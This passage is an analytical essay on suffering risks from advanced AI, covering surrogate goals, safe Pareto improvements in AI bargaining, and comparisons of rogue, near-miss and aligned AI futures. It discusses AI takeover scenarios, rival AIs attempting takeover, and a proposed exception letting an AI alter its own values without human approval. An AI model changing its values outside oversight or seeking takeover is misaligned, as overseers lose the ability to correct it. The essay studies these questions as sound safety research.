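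Alice can now threaten to burn the money. She loses nothing by switching to this threat, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make Bob's agent give in. But if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob's business is unharmed. In the same way, an AI that cared about suffering could adopt the goal of preventing rivals from making some harmless object. Arbital proposed a similar decoy to protect against sign errors, but here the AI has to take the harmless object as seriously as real torture.

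Alice must believe that the agent cares about burned money, or she will go back to the advertisements. She also has no reason to choose the harmless threat if the agent treats both threats identically. Bob can fix this by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But this could hurt him if Alice doesn't understand the arrangement, because she would still make the original threat, and the agent would be more likely to refuse it.

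Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could give language models such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumors about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in a directory. They wanted each model to give in to the threat to burn money exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary threat.

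Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better. In separate prompts, the model checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, translated it into an ordinary threat, and responded to the translation alone. Further training of GPT-3.5 worked slightly better than this method but had more side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn without anyone making a threat, such as a fire, the trained model's behavior changed by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 for the three-step method.

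The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats until the researchers told them not to. The experiment shows that developers can implement a surrogate goal in a simple case where a model either gives in or refuses. It doesn't test whether a real opponent would believe the goal was real or accept the change of target.

### Safe Pareto improvements

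Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off however they would otherwise have bargained. Agents can therefore adopt one without agreeing on what is fair or on who would have won. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. Each player does best by daring while the other swerves, and both do worst if both dare.

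Before playing, they sign a binding agreement to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper instead, reveal their choices together, and then do whatever the agreement specifies. The payoffs change as follows, with the first player's listed first:

| Choices | Original game | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
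| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change which choices make sense, so the players should choose as they would have before, and neither loses by signing. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of the original disaster, and otherwise both swerve. For the other results, the second player makes a concession that is worth 8 to the first and would never be rational in the original game. The first player gives part of that 8 back.

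Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of agreement on 50,000 randomly generated games of each of seven sizes. Agreements that let players pay each other or destroy some of their own winnings made improvements possible more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. But allowing payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, since payments can move the gains from one player to the other. Randomly generated games also may not resemble the disputes that AIs would have.

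Another method is renegotiation. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each agent submits a program that bargains as it normally would, but if the result is wasteful, the programs replace it with something better for both. DiGiovanni's research agenda describes two AIs negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share of those values, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but instead of the device being set off, each tries to take over without it. They could also agree to accept the result of a simulated war, as long as the simulation isn't detailed enough to contain soldiers who suffer.

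Making conflict less harmful may encourage agents to take more risks, as insurance can. An AI that would have demanded half might demand 60% because it expects renegotiation to prevent a disaster. If it then meets a rival that doesn't use renegotiation, the higher demand makes a real war more likely. DiGiovanni therefore wants AIs to make the same demands as they would without a safe Pareto improvement, but it is an open question how others could verify that they do. Two AIs might also insist on different improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem.

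The existing proof that self-interested agents would all adopt the same safe Pareto improvement assumes that they commit themselves at the same time and can verify exactly how the others would have responded to different commitments. It also assumes they believe that anyone who refuses to take part won't bargain more aggressively against those who do. DiGiovanni still expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability, because someone might accidentally rule them out first.

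The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun testing whether current models endorse commitments that would do so. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), a shortage of researchers is holding this work back. DiGiovanni is also unsure how well evidence from current models will apply to future ones.

A sensible safety rule could unintentionally prevent an AI from adopting surrogate goals. Developers might forbid the AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs could then kill everyone who could approve a change. DiGiovanni suggests letting an AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it can't reach any humans. He thinks this exception would add little risk of misalignment, but the AI would have to judge whether the exception applied, with nobody able to correct its mistakes. Surrogate goals may also work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining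 commitments, and the AI would probably have made many by the time a war killed its overseers.

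## Published comparisons and how far their rankings depend on assumptions

Several people have argued that one of these futures would be worse than another, but they often mean different things by "worse". Some compare expected suffering, while others compare how good or bad the future would be overall. The most detailed numerical comparison, by Tomasik in the mid-2010s, is between a "rogue" AI, such as a paperclip maximizer, and a "human-inspired" AI that carries out human values.

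### Tomasik's made-up numbers

Tomasik describes his figures as "made-up". They are in arbitrary units, with negative numbers for suffering the AI causes and positive numbers for suffering it prevents. He doesn't give totals, so the ones below are sums of his figures.

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines in workers, virtual scientists and internal processes | −20 | −30 |
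| Lab experiments, scientific simulations and exploration of possible minds | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that people would consider crazy | −10 | no figure |
| Wild animal suffering that environmentalists insist on preserving | no figure | −0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | no figure | −3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | no figure | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | no figure | −15 |
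| Unknown physics that allows a larger or longer-lasting universe | −100 | −70 |
| Ways to reduce suffering that nobody can imagine yet | no figure | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

The human-inspired AI ranks slightly worse. Human empathy makes its experiments less painful, as people have reduced the pain of laboratory animals. Empathy could also lead to kinder designs for workers, but satisfying human values is more complicated than making paperclips, so it may take more workers that can feel. Happy minds also need continuous computation, while finished paperclips can last a long time without any.

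The largest difference comes from simulations that people value for their own sake. These include violent games with conscious monsters, but also simulations with suffering that nobody pays attention to, such as a party in a room where spiders are eating insects on the ceiling. Tomasik doesn't expect most such simulations to contain intense suffering. He chose a large estimate because people might run an enormous number of simulations in some futures, and some of these simulations could be horrific.

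The table doesn't show which kind of AI is more likely to cause an s-risk, because its figures are expected amounts of suffering, not probabilities. The −100 for simulations run by people could mean a certain 100 units of suffering or a 1% chance of 10,000 units. In the second case, if every other figure were certain, 99 out of 100 human-inspired futures would total −128.2, much better than the rogue AI's −210. The human-inspired average would still be worse than the rogue AI's because of the one remaining future.

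### How easily the order changes

The two totals differ by only 18.2, so the order flips once the −100 for valued simulations shrinks below about −82. A society could shrink it by much more than that if it had unfeeling AI actors play the characters in its games. Other changes have very different effects:

| Change to the figures | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI | More suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
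| None | −210 | −228.2 | Human-inspired |
| Valued simulations cause 80 units, not 100 | −210 | −208.2 | Rogue, barely |
| Experiments are twice as bad in both futures | −290 | −288.2 | Rogue, barely |
| Subroutines are ten times as bad in both futures | −390 | −498.2 | Human-inspired |
| Sadists are ten times as bad | −210 | −363.2 | Human-inspired |
| No unknown physics and no unimagined ways to reduce suffering | −110 | −208.2 | Human-inspired |
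| The rogue AI is a minimizer | −60 | −228.2 | Human-inspired |

The totals are close only because of the most speculative items. Unknown physics and unimagined discoveries together give the human-inspired AI an advantage of 80 units. Without these two items, the human-inspired AI would cause almost twice as much suffering as the rogue AI.

For a minimizer, such as an AI that wants to eliminate cancer, Tomasik guesses that the −100 for unknown physics would become about +50 if expanding the universe is twice as easy as shrinking it. If one in five rogue AIs were minimizers, the average total across all rogue AIs would be −180.

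The table omits near misses and threats between AIs, and either could outweigh everything in it. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a near miss that causes 20,000 units of suffering, which adds −20 in expectation. Because a near miss produces a misaligned AI, we might add the −20 to the rogue AI's total, which would bring it to −230 and reverse the ranking. But near misses come from trying to build a human-inspired AI, and adding the −20 to that column instead would roughly double the gap. Tomasik says his analysis has "huge error bars" and that something he hasn't mentioned may dominate it.

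### Comparisons with extinction

Sotala and Gloor claim that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. How severe an s-risk is compared with extinction depends partly on moral views. In his interview for the Future of Life Institute, Sotala gave the example of a future with one galaxy of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies of happy people. People with some moral views would still prefer that future to extinction, though probably all of them would want to prevent the suffering.

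Sotala and Gloor support their prediction about probability with possible causes of suffering rather than figures. They argue that evolution and competition may push civilization in directions that are effectively random with respect to human values. A good future requires many things to go right at once, so random changes would mostly make the future worse. They also cite research showing that bad events affect people more strongly and for longer than good ones. On average, people never fully recover from divorce or disability, whereas the boost from a marriage or a new job almost disappears.

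This is a better argument for expecting disappointing futures than for expecting s-risks. Random change could also lead to a universe with few minds, or one full of minds that feel very little. The research on bad events describes human psychology, which the designers of digital minds wouldn't have to copy.

Sotala and Gloor also discuss a counterargument by Carl Shulman that resembles Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case for optimism. If civilizations can mass-produce intense pleasure or suffering, even a slight preference for pleasure could make total happiness exceed total suffering. But the same technology would let someone threaten extreme suffering, so s-risks could become more likely even if happiness also became more likely to outweigh suffering.

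When an interviewer for the Future of Life Institute assumed that s-risks were improbable, Sotala replied that some of his colleagues at the Foundational Research Institute (later the Center on Long-Term Risk) thought extreme suffering might be even more likely than extinction. He added that this depended on "a lot of assumptions".

DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. Gloor thinks the very best futures are a lot more likely than the very worst, because people would try to bring about the best, while the worst require things to go wrong in very specific ways. He considers it reasonable to treat moderately good and moderately bad futures as about equally likely. When a reader asked whether anyone had assigned probabilities to the s-risk scenarios on his map of possible futures, Gloor replied that nobody had done so in a principled way.

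Another drawback of calling s-risks "comparable to extinction" is that someone who raises their estimate of extinction risk from 1% to 10% must also raise their estimate of s-risk tenfold, even if they have learned nothing new about suffering.

### A few rough probabilities

The only probabilities for particular kinds of future come from informal remarks. In the LessWrong discussion *Seeking Estimates for P(Hell)*, someone deciding whether to donate to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, asked how likely it was that an AI would torture many conscious beings. One commenter put the probability of an uncontrolled AI creating "hells" at more than 1 in 10,000. Another considered an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought more carefully. This commenter put the probability that it would torture people as an end in itself at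 more than 1 in a million, since most people's morality may be very different from that of the site's readers. A third called torture by AI vanishingly unlikely.

Daniel Kokotajlo has informally estimated the probability of an error like SignFlip at 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. In another online discussion, a commenter gave less than a one-in-a-million chance that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anyone noticed a problem. The commenter had made the same mistake many times, and the systems had failed to learn. The sign error at OpenAI in 2019 was different because the model could already write well when its training went wrong.

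These figures are not a ranking of the futures, because different people gave them for different events and the two from the discussion of hells are only lower limits. It is also unclear whether the 1 in 10,000 already accounts for the chance that AI escapes control. If it does, and that chance is 10%, the suffering risk given an escape is more than 1 in 1,000.

The commenter who gave the 1 in 10,000 also supposed that an uncontrolled AI could support 10^30 people for 10^10 years and would use 10^-15 of its computing power for hells. The expected suffering would then be

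10^-4 × 10^30 × 10^10 × 10^-15 = 10^21 years of hell

This is over 300 million times as long as all human lives so far combined, even though the AI uses almost none of its resources for hells and probably creates none at all. The commenter therefore recommended heavily discounting any estimate of an astronomical impact. But nobody knows how large the discount should be, and its size could easily matter more than the original 1 in 10,000.

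### The claims side by side

The main claims differ in what they compare and in whether they involve any figures:

| Source | Claim | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Gloor | S-risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability | Comparison without figures |
| DiGiovanni | The worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction | Ranking by probability |
| DiGiovanni | Alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI | What is possible, without a ranking |
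| Tomasik | Human-inspired AI totals −228.2 and rogue AI −210 | Made-up expected amounts |
| Byrnes | Alignment work reduces s-risks on balance | Direction of an effect |
| Gloor | Alignment work is neutral or slightly good for reducing suffering, and very good if it focuses on the worst failures | Direction of an effect |
| Davidson, for Forethought | Human takeover may be worse than AI takeover | Tentative ranking by overall value |
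| A commenter on Forethought's essay, formerly at the Center on Long-Term Risk | Human takeover is probably better | Recollection of a ranking by overall value |
| Essay on ideological fanaticism | The worst futures may come from fanatics with aligned AI | Ranking by severity |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Threats may be among the largest sources of expected suffering | Ranking by expected suffering |
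| A commenter in *Seeking Estimates for P(Hell)* | An uncontrolled AI creates hells: more than 1 in 10,000 | Probability, lower limit |
| Another commenter there | An AI following humanity's idealized wishes tortures people: more than 1 in a million | Probability, lower limit |
| Kokotajlo | An AI pursues the reverse of human values: about 1 in 30,000 | Informal probability |

Few of these claims directly contradict each other. Davidson and the former Center on Long-Term Risk researcher disagree about the same two futures, but neither ranks them by suffering alone.

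DiGiovanni claims that alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for preventing s-risks. This is weaker than it may sound, because it only requires that an aligned AI has some chance of causing an s-risk and that a misaligned AI has some chance of not causing one. Both are almost certainly true, but that doesn't establish which AI is more dangerous. His more useful point is that preventing s-risks may require much less than full alignment. For example, developers might make an AI less likely to start destructive conflicts without solving the harder problem of making it do what people want.

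### When better alignment would increase the risk

DiGiovanni thinks alignment work is unlikely to robustly reduce s-risks. Such work would make an uncontrolled AI less likely and give people more time to think before they settle space, but it could also produce near misses or help a cruel ruler. The effect on total risk depends on which futures become less likely and which replace them.

Suppose that alignment research makes an indifferent AI less likely. Four-fifths of the probability it removes goes to aligned AI and one-fifth to near misses. The conditional suffering risk is 1% for an indifferent AI, 0.5% for an aligned one and n for a near miss. All these numbers are invented. For each unit of probability that moves, the total risk changes by

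0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × n − 1% = 0.2n − 0.6%

The total risk therefore rises only if n is greater than 3%. If the research moves ten percentage points of probability and n is 10%, the total risk rises by 0.14 percentage points.

The break-even point varies a great deal with the other assumptions:

| Share that becomes near misses | Risk from indifferent AI | Risk from aligned AI | Total risk rises if near-miss risk exceeds |
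|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 1% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 1/20 | 1% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 1/2 | 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 1/5 | 5% | 0.5% | 23% |
| 1/5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | Any value, even zero |

In the last row, an aligned AI is five times as likely as an indifferent one to cause an s-risk, so alignment research increases the risk even if every near miss is harmless. Someone could reasonably choose numbers like these if they think that paperclip factories would contain almost no suffering but that people would fill space with wildlife and games.

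The break-even point for expected suffering is much lower if near misses cause more suffering than other s-risks. If they cause 100 times as much, it drops from 3% in the original example to 0.03%. Kokotajlo's estimate for SignFlip is 1 in 30,000 overall. If a tenth of all futures are near misses, that means 1 in 3,000 given a near miss, or about 0.033%. But his estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, and the figures of 100 and a tenth are invented, so the probability could fall on either side of the break-even point.

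Byrnes would reject the starting point of this example, because he expects near misses by default. In his view, research mostly turns near misses into aligned AI. The total risk then changes by 0.5% − n for each unit of probability moved, so it falls whenever near misses are riskier than aligned AI. If n is 10%, this reduction outweighs the harm from indifferent AIs that become near misses, as long as less than about 87% of the probability that moves comes from indifferent AI.

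Gloor expects most flawed attempts at alignment, or near misses, to produce no more suffering than a typical misaligned AI, but thinks the worst ones could be worse than the average s-risk. If he is right, the average risk from near misses is a poor guide to the effect of a particular project. For example, a project that prevents only sign errors could greatly reduce expected suffering without making near misses any rarer.

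The commenter who estimated the risk of hells gave about a 70% chance that MIRI's work was good for reducing suffering and a 30% chance that it was bad. With those odds, the work reduces expected suffering only if the harm in the bad case is less than about 2.3 times the benefit in the good case. The commenter considered its expected value very positive. Someone who thinks near misses could be a hundred times as bad as other s-risks might accept the same 70% and still conclude that its expected value is negative.

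### Takeover probabilities as weights

We can use estimates of how likely AI is to take over to decide how much weight to give to misaligned AI, but not to judge how much suffering it would cause. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of extinction within a decade, but judged current models low-risk.

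Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that people in the AI industry often give a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI wiping out humanity.

Neither Christiano's statement nor Hubinger's estimate gives the probability of an s-risk, since an AI that kills everyone might cause almost no suffering afterward. Extinction also differs from takeover, because an AI could take over without killing everyone. A takeover by several rival AIs could lead to a multipolar future.

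Suppose that T is the probability of takeover by a misaligned singleton, and that the conditional suffering risk is 1% after such a takeover and 0.5% in all other futures. The total risk is then

T × 1% + (1 − T) × 0.5%

The total is 0.55% if T is 10% and 0.75% if T is 50%, so a fivefold difference in T changes the total by only about a third. Keeping T at 10% but raising the suffering risk after a takeover from 1% to 10% increases the total to 1.45%.

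A higher probability of takeover can even reduce the total risk of astronomical suffering. If that risk were 0.5% with takeover and 1% without it, raising the probability of takeover from 10% to 50% would lower the total from 0.95% to 0.75%. Someone can therefore agree with Christiano that takeover is likely without thinking that it makes astronomical suffering more likely.

### What explains the disagreements

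Much of the dispute over alignment work depends on what kind of AI people would build without it. Modern training methods make Byrnes's view that it would be a near miss more plausible, which makes better alignment look more useful for preventing suffering. A comparison such as Tomasik's, between aligned AI and a paperclip maximizer, may therefore leave out the most likely kind of misaligned AI.

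Disagreements about human control depend heavily on how much weight to give rare acts of deliberate cruelty. In Tomasik's table, sadists cause only 15 of the 278.2 units of suffering in the human-inspired future, or about 5%. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* treats malevolent people and fanatics as a much more serious danger, because they might steer the future toward astronomical suffering. If sadists were ten times as bad as Tomasik assumed, they would be the largest item in his table. But their contribution would still be small if laws or rival powers nearly always kept such people from controlling much computing power.

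Another source of disagreement is whether happiness counts. It does in Forethought's comparison of human and AI takeover, which mentions s-risks only briefly.

The nature of sentience affects how much suffering almost every future would contain, but it may not change which future is worst. If simple programs can suffer, both of Tomasik's figures for subroutines should be much larger, and the human-inspired AI is still worse than the rogue AI. The order is more likely to change if an assumption about sentience affects one future more than the other. For example, if scientific simulations can suffer but game characters can't, most of the suffering that Tomasik attributes to valued simulations disappears, and the rogue AI becomes the worse of the two.
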